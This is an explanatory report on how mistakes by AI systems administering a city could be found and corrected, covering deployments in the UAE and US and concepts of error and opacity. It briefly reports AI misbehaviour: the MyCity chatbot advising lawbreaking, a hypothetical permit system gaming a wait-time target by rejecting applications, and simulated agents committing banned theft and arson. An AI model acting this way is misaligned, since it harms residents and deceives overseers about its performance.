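# How mistakes by an AI that runs a city could be found and corrected

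## What would an automated urban manager do?

An automated urban manager is an AI system, or a group of them, that makes a city's administrative decisions or effectively determines them. In an administrative decision, a public body applies rules or its own discretion to a person, a property or a place, as when it grants a building permit, issues a parking fine or retimes a traffic light. No city has handed its whole administration to such a system, but many use AI for parts of the work, and some governments, most openly in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), plan to automate much more of it within a year or two. How people could find and correct the system's mistakes depends first on what it decides and how it works.

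### What a city decides

Most of a city's decisions concern one person or one property. An official checks a homeowner's drawings against the building code and grants or refuses a permit. A warden fines the owner of a parked car, a caseworker works out whether a household qualifies for a benefit, and an inspector passes or closes a restaurant kitchen. A dispatcher picks the ambulance and perhaps the hospital. A city makes thousands of decisions like these. The person affected usually learns the outcome, and there is often a written rule that it should match.

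Budgets, traffic plans and draft ordinances (local laws, which Kingsland has already used AI to help write) apply to the whole city, so no particular resident gets a letter about them. If a signal plan sends lorries past a school, it harms several thousand people a little at a time. The plan may not have broken any rule, and the complaint would be that it was designed for the wrong goal.

Automation blurs this division. An inspector who applies the code too strictly mishandles only their own cases. If a city sets its software to apply the code that strictly, it has in effect made a general decision, but the results appear as thousands of individual refusals that look unrelated.

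### Five kinds of system

Officials use the word "AI" for very different systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems into five classes, and separates two classes only when the difference between them changes what a citizen, an official or an auditor can do.

In a *hand-coded* system, programmers write every decision rule. Several US states have run benefits offices on such software, including Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, and the failures typically came from miscoded rules or from policy that the software distorted. Written rules can also do unintended harm. The typology gives the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which seems neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave.

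A *glass box* is a system that learns its rules from past data in a form experts can read. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its formula, logistic regression, adds up weighted facts about a case and converts the total into a probability. An auditor can look up each weight to see which facts raise a score.

A *black box*, such as a deep neural network, also learns from data, but even experts cannot usefully follow its logic, so auditors have to test it by giving it cases and studying the results. Amazon scrapped a model for screening job applications after it had learned from ten years of résumés to mark down those that mentioned women's colleges. No single rule in the model contained the bias, so nobody could have found it by reading the rules.

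*General-purpose* systems are black boxes that a developer trains on a broad task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and that other people adapt to their own uses. They include the large language models behind today's chatbots. A city that uses one usually has not trained it and cannot inspect the training data, and may be tempted to rely on the developer's test scores instead of running its own tests. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to guide business owners through local rules, but the chatbot wrongly advised that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

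An *agentic* system, or agent, is usually a general-purpose model with tools that let it carry out a series of steps, such as looking up a record, querying another department and issuing a document. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, along these lines, and hopes it will eventually coordinate the agents of different agencies. A supervisor can check a chatbot's answers one at a time, but an agent may have taken twenty steps across three databases before anyone looks. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore argue that oversight has to move from judging finished outputs to monitoring the process as it runs.

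They also reviewed 91 much-cited papers on AI in government. None studied agents empirically, and 50 gave too little detail to identify the kind of system they discussed. Much of the evidence on errors in automated government therefore comes from older and simpler systems than the ones governments now want to install.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

US cities mostly use AI to check paperwork before a person sees it. Sequeira, in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, describes how Honolulu runs building applications through CivCheck, a program that compares them with local codes and flags anything missing. The city reports that applications for one- and two-family homes now need 1.4 rounds of review on average, down from 3.4, and applicants spend 32.5 days in the process, down from 73. Honolulu replaced its whole permitting platform in the same overhaul, so CivCheck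 may not account for all of the improvement.

Those figures measure speed. Seattle tested the accuracy of the same tool in a pilot and found it was right 87% of the time on whether an application was complete and 92% of the time on whether a design complied with the rules. Officials there thought it was promising but were not ready to adopt it fully. Denver approved a five-year, $4.6 million contract, hoping to raise the share of applications that staff accept the first time from 37% to 80%. The council voted 10 to 1. The dissenter, Flor Alvidrez, cited reports that AI systems are inaccurate when they have to interpret complex rules, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract*.

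People still make the final decision in these schemes, at least formally. Louisville, which is testing a similar tool, says its employees remain responsible for permit reviews and decisions. The co-chief executive of the company that owns CivCheck told Sequeira that the planner is responsible for catching the tool's mistakes.

Abu Dhabi wants to be the world's first "AI-native" government by the end of 2027. The plan has a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) and aims for full digitisation of government processes and more than 200 AI tools, according to the UAE's state news agency, WAM (*Department of Government Enablement records landmark year under AI-native vision*, 2026). By September 2026 more than 100 AI uses were running. Wesam Lootah, an official at the department in charge, told the newspaper Gulf News that human oversight remained essential where accountability, fairness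 or public confidence mattered most (*AI Everything Abu Dhabi*).

The part of this programme closest to an automated urban manager is an initiative with OpenAI, announced in November 2026, to turn regulations into a form that AI models can apply. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that only one pilot exists so far, on food imports. The AI system checks an application and its documents against the regulations, links each finding to the relevant rule, and presents the result to an official. Faisal Al Hawi, who directs the department's AI Factory, told The National that complex cases that used to take a few days to a week now take minutes, and that "judgment and decisions" stay with the human. Building permits, business licences and inspections are among the next targets.

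It is hard to tell from statements like that how much the human still decides. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi says governments should use AI to 'rewire' services* (2026) reports that another official of the department, Najyb Al Maskari, wants AI to complete everything up to authorisation and leave the final approval to people. Officials who receive a finished assessment might examine it closely or just sign it, and if nearly all of them just sign, the software is making the decisions.

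Emergency dispatchers have even less time to disagree with software. In Abu Dhabi, software from the company Presight can combine patient records, hospital capacity and operating theatre availability to help choose where an ambulance goes. *'Invisible' AI saves lives in Abu Dhabi* (Khaleej Times, 2026) relies largely on Presight's own chief executive for this account, who also said that expecting AI to make all the decisions would mean abdicating to a machine.

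A few working systems do without the signature. Dubai's land department launched a property registration platform in September 2026 on which AI reads identity papers and sales contracts and fills in the form. If the transaction then satisfies the department's written rules, it is eligible for approval on submission, according to WAM's *Dubai Land Department launches AI-powered Initial Registration platform for real estate developers* (2026). Because the rules are applied to what a learned model has read, even a clear rule could yield a wrong approval if the model misread a contract. Abu Dhabi's public-services app, TAMM, has a feature that handles licence renewals and medical appointments before the user asks. Dubai's municipality also plans to issue permits for some buildings automatically, in three phases, according to Saseendran's *Dubai to cut building permit processing times from days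 to minutes* (August 2026). An automatic refusal or penalty would be a bigger step than these, which all give people something.

The UAE's federal government has the broadest target, which covers national ministries and is separate from Abu Dhabi's plan. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of federal sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026) adds that the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it, and will introduce it in phases while continuously assessing performance.

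The systems launched so far are more modest than that wording suggests. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes the first four agents, which mostly help staff with tax audits, procurement, customer enquiries and technical support. In September the Cabinet unveiled an AI adviser made up of 32 assistants that analyse policies, draft laws and give ministers recommendations, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). These assistants contribute to decisions that bind everyone, though ministers still make them. WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) shows that the project's first phase covered training, surveying services and setting priorities, and that the agentic projects proposed by ministries had yet to launch.

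On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy. Its targets, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), include a 90% improvement in the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs. Measuring that improvement would require knowing how accurate the outputs are today. Whether the government reaches 50% may depend on what it counts. In *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the figure is achievable if it includes services where AI merely assists. He said trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

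*The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities* (Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues, 2023) defines China's "city brains" as large AI systems on digital platforms that can manage transport, safety, health and planning in real time. The paper distinguishes them from older data dashboards, which only inform officials, because a city brain makes decisions itself, for example about traffic.

The city brain in Beijing's Haidian district, which has about 3 million residents, draws on more than 14,000 cameras and 20,000 environmental sensors. Officials act on its predictions by reinforcing riverbanks, and police officers go to places where it forecasts crime. Trinity College Dublin's *New research outlines pitfalls of posthuman, AI governance* (2025) reports that its predictions are between 60% and 90% accurate, and that more than 500 Chinese cities are developing city brains, though they may not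 have working ones yet. In Airport Technology's *From insight to action*, which Huawei sponsored, a vice-president of Huawei, which sells such systems, described a completely autonomous procedure for detecting and dealing with unlicensed street traders in Shenzhen. If the description is accurate, that system already acts against residents without waiting for an official.

### An imaginary city

Few of these governments publish how often their systems are wrong, so the arithmetic in later sections uses an imaginary city. Its automated urban manager makes 100,000 decisions a year, and 1,000 of them are wrong. That is about 274 decisions a day, fewer than three of them wrong. For comparison, Abu Dhabi issued over 11,000 building permits in 2025, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi accelerates urban growth with 75 million square metres*. Many of them presumably went through BINAA, the city's AI permit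 platform. The assumed error rate of 1% is optimistic. Seattle's pilot found 8 to 13 wrong answers in every 100, though its tool only screens applications.

An *error* is a decision that is wrong on the facts, on the available evidence, in law, or because the system pursued the wrong goal. A *false positive* is an unwarranted action against someone. A *false negative* is a failure to act when action was warranted.

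| Decision | False positive | False negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | Fining a driver who parked legally | Missing a car that blocks a hydrant |
| Building permit | Refusing plans that meet the code | Approving plans that break it |
| Benefit | Cutting off a household that qualifies | Paying one that does not |
| Kitchen inspection | Closing a clean kitchen | Passing a dirty one |

The 1,000 errors could fall mostly in either column, and which one strongly affects whether anyone notices them. A driver who is wrongly fined has a reason to complain, but the owner of a wrongly approved building does not, and the neighbours may never hear of the mistake. Budgets and traffic plans don't fit the table well because, when they go wrong, the fault is usually in the goal.

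In this report, *opacity* is a person's inability to learn how a system reached a decision, whether because of secrecy, lack of expertise or the system's complexity. An *audit* is an examination of a system's decisions or workings by someone who does not run it. To *contest* a decision is to argue that it was wrong and ask the city to reverse it. A homeowner who gets a permit by redrawing the plans until the software accepts them has not contested the earlier refusal.

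## Can a highly capable system still be wrong?

Yes, though greater capability removes some kinds of mistake. A more capable system reads documents more accurately and estimates risks more closely, but it can do much less about missing information, false records or a badly chosen goal. A decision can also be wrong by one standard and right by another, so the standards have to be chosen before the decision can be judged.

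### Three standards for one decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes three decisions: the one that fits the facts, the one that the available evidence warrants, and the one that the system makes. Its examples are bank loans and accusations of cheating in exams, but the same distinctions apply to an AI that runs a city.

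Suppose a city has to decide whether to close an old parking garage until an engineer has examined it. It wants to close garages that have a serious structural fault and leave the rest open. Let y = 1 if this garage has such a fault and y = 0 if it does not, and let a decision of 1 mean "close". The decision that fits the facts, which the paper calls *normatively correct*, is then

d* = y

"Normatively" refers here to the decision-maker's own aims, whether or not those aims are good ones.

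Nobody can observe y without drilling into the concrete. The city does know some features of the garage, x, such as its age, design and repair history, and these imply some probability of a fault, p(x). The city also has to pick a threshold, τ (tau), above which it will act. The decision that the evidence warrants, or the *epistemically correct* one, is

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold for closing a garage reflects how the city weighs a missed fault against a needless closure. If the city closes every garage with more than a 20% chance of a fault, it is treating a missed fault as four times as bad as a needless closure, because a garage at the 20% threshold is four times as likely to be sound as faulty.

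In practice the city doesn't know the true probabilities, and may not know the true features either. It has a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, and whatever its database holds about the garage, x̃. The actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the owner reinforced the garage in 2021, but the database has no record of the repair. Given the repair, the true probability of a fault is 5%. Without that record, the model estimates it at 30%, and the system closes the garage.

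| Decision | If the garage is sound | If it has a fault anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits the facts (d*) | Leave open | Close |
| Warranted by the evidence (d) | Leave open | Leave open |
| Actually made (d̂) | Close | Close |

The evidence does not justify closing the garage in either column. In the second, the closure is still the right outcome because the garage is in fact dangerous, and an inspector who reasoned perfectly from the correct records would have left it open. One good or bad outcome is therefore weak evidence about how well a system decides.

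### Misreading the law and pursuing the wrong goal

The scheme takes the city's aim and threshold as given. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside disputes about the decision-maker's norms, so the scheme does not cover two kinds of error that matter a great deal in government.

One way a highly capable system can still be wrong is by misreading the law. If an ordinance allows closure only for faults that threaten collapse, and the system also counts cracked paving, it may estimate the probability of a fault perfectly but include faults that don't legally justify closure.

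New York's public MyCity chatbot made errors of this kind, such as advising that employers could take a cut of workers' tips. The city launched it in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI service and more than 2,000 city web pages. For The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), reporters asked it questions that a business owner or landlord might ask. One reporter asked whether landlords must accept tenants with housing vouchers (they must, with rare exceptions) and got the right answer, but ten staff members then asked the same question and all got the wrong one.

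In the tips answer, which Futurism quotes, the chatbot correctly stated that employers must report the tips their workers declare, then concluded that employers could "therefore" keep a portion. That rule concerns reporting and has no bearing on who owns the money, so a citation alone would not have exposed the mistake. Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot links each finding to a regulation, but the link likewise helps only if the official checks that the regulation supports the finding.

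Eric Adams, then the mayor, promised to fix the chatbot, and the city added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). Officials later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would take. It stayed online for almost two more years. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Zohran Mamdani, a new mayor looking for budget savings, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February. A member of his transition team had read The Markup's coverage.

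The reporters chose their questions, so their tests don't show how often the chatbot was wrong overall. The chatbot also ran on technology from 2023, and a current model would very probably get the tips question right. Greater capability helps prevent this kind of legal error, but it helps less where an ordinance uses a word like "reasonable" and competent lawyers disagree about what it requires.

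The other omitted error is pursuing the wrong goal, which skill at the task does not prevent. If the city tells its system only to prevent collapses, the system might close 300 garages. This would achieve the goal it was given, but drivers would be left to park in the bus lanes.

### Chance and missing information

An AI that estimates risks perfectly can still make mistakes. If 1,000 buildings each have exactly a 5% chance of a serious fault, about 50 of them are faulty. Nothing in the records distinguishes those from the other 950, so even a more intelligent system couldn't identify them from the same records. If the city closes buildings only when the risk is at least 20%, it leaves all 1,000 open and misses about 50 faults. If it lowers the threshold to 4%, it closes all 1,000, about 950 of them needlessly.

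New information can reduce the number of faults the city misses. Suppose a drone survey finds that 100 buildings each have a 41% chance of a fault and 900 each have a 1% chance, for an expected total of 50 faults. If the city closes every building with at least a 20% chance of a fault, it closes the 100 and, on average, catches 41 faults and misses 9.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that a decision-maker who uses extra evidence perfectly should expect no more wrong decisions than before. For a plain count of errors, this is guaranteed only when the decision threshold is 50%, which treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. In the drone example, missed faults fall from 50 to 9, but the city closes 59 sound buildings, so total errors rise from 50 to 68. If a missed fault counts as four needless closures, the total harm still falls from 200 to 95. An official who reported only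 the number of errors would make a useful survey look like a failure.

A more capable system might be better at choosing which survey to order, but it still could not foresee everything. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a loan applicant who would win the lottery and repay the loan, even though everything known about them when they apply suggests they will default.

Greater capability does the most to bring the estimate p̂ closer to the true probability when the error comes from a crude model or poor use of data. However, models that perform equally well overall can still disagree about a particular building.

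### False and stale records

The garage owner's trouble came from a missing record. Freiesleben and colleagues give other examples, such as an out-of-date employment status or a court judgment against somebody with the same name. Even an excellent model will draw a wrong conclusion from records like these, and may be very confident in it. The person affected may not notice the error, since people usually know only the details they entered themselves.

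Greater capability helps if the correct information is somewhere in the city's files. A system that can read every department's documents might find the contractor's invoice for the 2021 repair and flag the database entry as possibly wrong. If nobody filed a record of the repair, the system can't find the error this way, and someone has to go and look at the garage.

### A measurable target in place of the real aim

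Cities often can't measure what they care about, so they measure something close to it. A mayor who wants better service for builders might tell the system to shorten the average wait for a permit. The system could do that by rejecting doubtful applications on arrival, because the wait is counted from zero when a builder reapplies. A more capable system would probably find more such shortcuts, so greater capability can make this kind of error worse.

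New York had a long dispute about a target of this kind in the 1970s. In 1968 its fire department and the New York City-RAND Institute, a research body, had begun a joint project to cope with a steep rise in demand. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes one of the resulting tools, which predicts how long fire companies take on average to reach a fire in a given region. Its inputs are the region's area, the number of companies stationed there, the rate of alarms and the time each alarm takes. When alarms are more frequent or last longer, fewer companies are free, so the next one sent has further to drive.

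In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, it also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that might be less serious. These figures come from the modellers' own 1975 account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. According to RAND's summary of the travel-time model, the changes rested partly on the modellers' analysis.

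People edited the computer's suggestions. *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s* quotes an article that describes how the department listed companies that made few runs and whose closure would add least to predicted response times. Senior chiefs then added features to x, in the terms used above, by replacing listed companies that mattered for reasons missing from the data, such as a nearby hospital or gas tanks.

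Fires devastated large parts of the South Bronx during the decade. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, Wallace and Wallace (2017) put much of the blame on the service cuts that the institute and the federal housing department recommended between 1969 and 1976. The two epidemiologists obtained RAND's reports in 1973, thought them pseudoscience and campaigned against the closures. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx* criticises the data as small and biased, and alleges that the analysis ignored the river when it estimated travel times between Harlem and the South Bronx. It also says that RAND recommended 13 closures in the Bronx. That figure is hard to reconcile with the six companies disbanded across the whole city in November 1972, though the city may not have followed every recommendation, or may have closed more companies later.

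The modellers rejected the Wallaces' critique. They opened their 1980 reply, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, by objecting that the critique repeated allegations more than three years old and did not address the paper it was supposed to answer, which was about transferring the models to other agencies.

That objection may be fair, but a model can predict travel times well and still be a poor guide to closures, because travel time is only part of what protects a neighbourhood. The critics' larger claim, that the cuts caused much of the burning, is harder to establish. Residents were leaving the South Bronx and buildings were standing empty in the same years, and nobody can rerun the decade with the fire companies in place. Even with better software that handled the river correctly, the city would still have had to decide whether average travel time was the right thing to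 protect.

### Conditions that change

A model trained on past data goes out of date as buildings age, rents rise or storms get worse. A capable system may detect these changes sooner, particularly in traffic, where results come back within minutes, but a mistake in a building code can take decades to show.

Governing is also difficult because decisions change the conditions they respond to. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) studied this by making a small language model, GPT-5 nano, the mayor of an imaginary city of one million people during an epidemic. Each week, GPT-5 nano received the latest case numbers and a few of its own past decisions, and chose how far to shut down businesses, from 0% to 100%. A standard mathematical model of disease then calculated the next week's cases. In one version of the city, only official restrictions slowed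 the disease. In the other, residents also grew more careful as cases rose and relaxed as they fell. The researchers ran each version ten times over a simulated year.

Without help, GPT-5 nano mostly reacted to cases after they had risen. When the researchers gave it a short, plain explanation of feedback (infections cause more infections, and restrictions lower later cases), total cases fell by about a third. Its training data almost certainly included these facts, so it seems the model did not apply them unprompted.

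The researchers also averaged the decisions of ten copies. In the simpler city, this raised total cases by about a third without the explanation but cut them by half with it. Averaging cancels random differences between copies but leaves any bias they share. The researchers attribute the increase partly to a shared reluctance to change last week's policy, and partly to the occasional copy that chose to lift all restrictions and so lowered the average.

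However, the unaided mayor was not obviously wrong. Its instructions were to keep the city open by default and restrict business only when case numbers clearly justified it. The study counted cases but not economic losses. In the simpler city, fewer cases came with stronger restrictions, so some of the "improvement" may just be a different trade-off between health and business. The second city gives better evidence of a real mistake, because the informed mayor reduced cases mainly by acting sooner, without necessarily restricting more. Both cities were also unrealistically easy to govern, since the mayor had exact case counts every week.

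Other AI systems can also be part of the changing conditions. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where AI agents had to earn energy to survive and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. They ran five parallel versions of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software still allowed them.

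*Emergence World*, Emergence AI's summary of its own work, reports widely different results. The town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded no crimes and kept all ten agents alive. Gemini 3 Flash's town had 683 crimes. Grok 4.1 Fast's town reached 183 in about four days and then collapsed. GPT-5-mini's agents neglected to keep themselves alive and were all dead within a week, but an audit that checked only for broken rules would have rated their town well because they committed only two crimes.

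Agents running on Claude committed crimes in the mixed town, although they behaved well among copies of themselves. A city whose departments buy agents from different suppliers therefore has reason to test them together as well as separately. The all-Claude town may also have had a weakness. Its agents cast 98% of their votes on 58 proposals in favour, and agents that nearly always agree are unlikely to catch one another's mistakes.

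These figures come from one representative run of each town, although the developer reports that repeated runs followed the same broad pattern. The developer makes no causal claims about the models, and newer ones have since overtaken all of them. A game in which agents can commit arson is also very different from the work of a permit office.

### Different answers to the same question

A system that can do a task may still fail at it some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they got credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and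 the different versions.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks, because its starting questions were limited to those that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. This pattern is still relevant to a city, where an AI would need visual perception to interpret building plans, kitchen photographs and images of parked cars.

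Better models are more consistent. Among the 12 that the paper plots, the score for consistent success runs from 18.6% to 92.4%. But systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Two permit systems might both be right 97% of the time. One gets the same 3% of applications wrong every time, perhaps because they all involve an unusual kind of roof. The other has a 3% chance of failing on any application. If those failures are independent, the city could cut the second system's error rate to about 0.3% by running each application three times and taking the majority answer. This would not correct the first system's errors, because that system would give the same wrong answer each time.

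Inconsistency is also the easiest error to prove. If the system rejects a homeowner's plans on Monday and approves the same plans on Tuesday under the same clear rule, one of the decisions must be wrong, even if nobody yet knows which.

### When a plan has no correct answer

In the garage case, a fact, y, would settle who was right, but many planning decisions have no such fact. Berkeley professors Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made this argument in 1973 in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning". They contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or winning at chess, with "wicked" ones, by which they meant tricky rather than immoral.

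A tame problem has a clear statement and a test for solutions. In a wicked problem, how people state the problem depends on what they think should be done. If a district has too many fires, one official may blame a shortage of fire companies, another bad wiring and a third landlords who no longer maintain their buildings, and each explanation implies a different remedy. Rittel and Webber held that solutions to wicked problems are better or worse, not true or false, and that people with different interests and values will judge them differently. There is no final test, because a solution's consequences continue for years. The city also can't practise, because closing a station or building a road changes people's lives.

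A decision such as where to run a bus route may have no single best answer. A more capable system could forecast the effects of ten routes far better than any planner, but there is no fact about how many minutes of a commuter's time one family's quiet street is worth. Somebody has to choose how to weigh them. If a system produces a single "optimal" route, either someone gave it those weights or it adopted them without disclosing them.

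Plans can still be wrong. A plan can break the law, rest on a false traffic count or fail to achieve its predicted travel time. It can also be worse than an available alternative for everyone affected, whatever weights they prefer. Most large decisions mix factual questions with questions that have no factual answer. The fire closures raised the factual question of how long an engine takes to cross a river, and also the question of how much extra risk the Bronx should bear to save the city money.

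### Compared with whom?

People make all of these mistakes as well. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) opens with a remark by Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, that human administrators "satisfice", or settle for a good enough option, because they lack the wits to find the best one. An overworked inspector can't read every department's files on a garage, and may judge the same crack differently when tired.

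Reliable figures for how often city officials make mistakes are hard to find. Exam marking is a rough substitute, since an examiner also applies a written standard to somebody's work. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) brings together several studies of it. In one, of a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In another, 28 people grading programming work with a shared marking guide barely agreed with one another, and were inconsistent when they graded the same work again. The paper proposes exams run by AI, which is a reason for it to emphasize human failings, but it doesn't claim that AI marking is flawless, and it argues that any examiner, human or machine, needs testing.

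If one in 25 of the imaginary city's 100,000 yearly decisions depended on which official handled the file, chance would decide 4,000 cases a year. The city's automated manager makes 1,000 errors. This comparison is only an illustration, because a difference in strictness between examiners is not the same as a wrong permit. It still shows why a list of AI failures is a poor argument for keeping people in charge of every decision, since a resident who wrongly loses a benefit is no better off if a human made the mistake.

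The kinds of error matter as well as the total. A system could halve the number of errors and still do more harm if it missed fewer parking offences but cut off help to more families who qualify for it. Different officials also tend to make different mistakes, so a second official has a fair chance of catching the first one's error, while a second run of the same software may repeat it. Even if a city had shown that its system was better overall, it would still have to decide how far its officials should defer to it in a particular case.

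A fair trial would give the system and ordinary reviewers the same few hundred old permit files, without the original outcomes, and have a panel of experts decide the right answers. The experts would probably disagree about some files too.

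## Why are its judgements hard to understand?

A trial on old permit files can measure how often a system is wrong, but a homeowner whose plans the system has refused wants to know why. They may never find out, because the city or its supplier keeps the method secret, because they lack the training to understand it, or because it is too complicated for anyone to understand. Jenna Burrell distinguished these three sources of opacity in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, and each needs a different remedy.

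### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle to remove, at least in principle, because somebody already has the information and could release it. A city can require disclosure in its contract with a supplier, and a court or legislature can order it.

Disclosing a formula may not help the person who asked for it. A statistician could check Allegheny County's child-welfare formula line by line, but most parents who receive a score of 17 out of 20 could not. They need someone to interpret it, such as an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints) or a charity with a statistician on its staff. Training caseworkers would help too, since they can't explain a formula they don't understand.

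The model's complexity remains a problem even if the owner discloses everything to experts. A large language model contains billions of learned numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "refuse garages within two metres of a boundary". Burrell argued that models like this combine far more factors than a person can hold in mind, in ways that need not match any human concept. A city could avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model. Otherwise, it has to rely on testing and on methods that partly explain how the model works.

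*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) points out that complexity is partly a choice. It says that an explainable model often performs nearly as well as an opaque one, and that a city can disclose the objective and training data even of an opaque model. The claim about performance is easier to accept for a risk score calculated from a table of facts than for a system that reads architects' drawings.

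### When secrecy protects the decision-maker

New York City assigns pupils to schools with an algorithm that combines priority rules and random numbers. According to Cofone and Strandburg, the city does not disclose the process to families, and officials defend this by citing trade secrets and a fear that parents would game the system. It is unclear how parents could manipulate the random numbers.

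Cofone and Strandburg argue that agencies and suppliers have their own reasons to claim that disclosure is risky. They treat the public as a *principal* and the decision-maker as its *agent*, which in economics means someone who acts on another's behalf but knows more about the work and has partly different interests. Disclosure can bring an agency embarrassment, lawsuits and extra work, while most of the benefit goes to residents. An agency that has bought a poor system, or spent too little on improving it, can gain by exaggerating the risks of disclosure. A supplier also gains if its rivals never learn enough to build something better.

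They use "gaming" to mean behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold. The system's criteria have to be a loose stand-in for what the city cares about. People have to be able to change the characteristics that the city discloses. The change has to take little enough money or effort to be worthwhile. It also has to improve their result without making them more deserving. A landlord who installs smoke alarms after learning that the system checks for them is not gaming it.

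One example is a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it asks applicants to volunteer once for ten hours, plenty of uncommitted people will do it. If it asks for ten hours a week over five years, hardly any of them will. An accurate test is usually hard to game for the same reason that it is accurate, and a very inaccurate test is barely worth protecting.

Some claims about gaming are sound. If a city published the streets and times of its parking patrols, drivers could park illegally everywhere else. This case would meet all four conditions. Cofone and Strandburg also accept that secrecy is sometimes the best policy for a moderately accurate test, when a more accurate test would be too difficult or expensive to design. Even then, the city could show the details to an oversight body without publishing them.

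Trade secrets exist mainly to let a company recover what it spent on an invention before rivals copy it, so the case for them depends on who paid to develop the system. That purpose gives a city no reason to keep a system secret if its own staff built it, and little reason if it commissioned a custom design, because the price can cover the development costs. The case is stronger for a ready-made product that a company sells to many cities, especially a good one that rivals would want to copy.

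Even a good product rarely justifies unlimited secrecy. Rivals can buy most products and take them apart, so how they work stays secret only for a while. Rivals can't easily do this with a system whose output is thousands of separate letters to residents.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any particular agency is hiding something. The article's opening example, Amazon's biased recruitment model, is weak because Amazon found the bias itself. The argument is also hard to apply, since secrecy is hardest to justify for bad systems and outsiders don't know which systems are bad. Cofone and Strandburg would start by making agencies disclose their error rates, which applicants can't use to game the system.

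### Counterfactual explanations

If the homeowner still can't follow the model after the city has disclosed everything it can, software can produce an explanation of the one decision that affects them. One common type, a *counterfactual explanation*, describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. The software alters details of the application and runs each altered version through the model. Of the versions that get a different answer, it reports the one closest to the original. The homeowner's letter might read "approved if the plot were 20 square metres larger".

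Knowing that a slightly larger plot would have been approved is useful to someone who can buy a strip of the neighbour's garden. It is much less useful to someone who wants to argue that the refusal was wrong. They could say that two plots so similar in size deserve the same answer, but the law may set a minimum size that falls between them. Every threshold separates some nearly identical cases, just as an age limit separates a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

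If no such threshold applies, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the mistake could be the hypothetical approval of the larger plot. Freiesleben and colleagues found a case like this in a set of 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for 38 more would make anyone a better risk. Still, a sensible lender might have refused both requests.

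The researchers picked this applicant because, of everyone the model refused, this applicant had the closest counterfactual. They had also let the model overfit, meaning it learned quirks of its training data, and it was right only 68% of the time. A better model would presumably produce fewer such oddities.

### Local approximations

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, imitates a complex model with a simple formula that is meant to hold only near one case. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the application and records the model's estimate, p̂, for each. It then fits a formula such as

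g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

in which x₁ might be the area of the plot and x₂ the height of the house. The software picks the weights, w, that bring g as close as possible to p̂ across those copies. A positive w₁ means that, around this case, a larger plot raises the model's estimate. The homeowner can then compare the sign of each weight with common sense.

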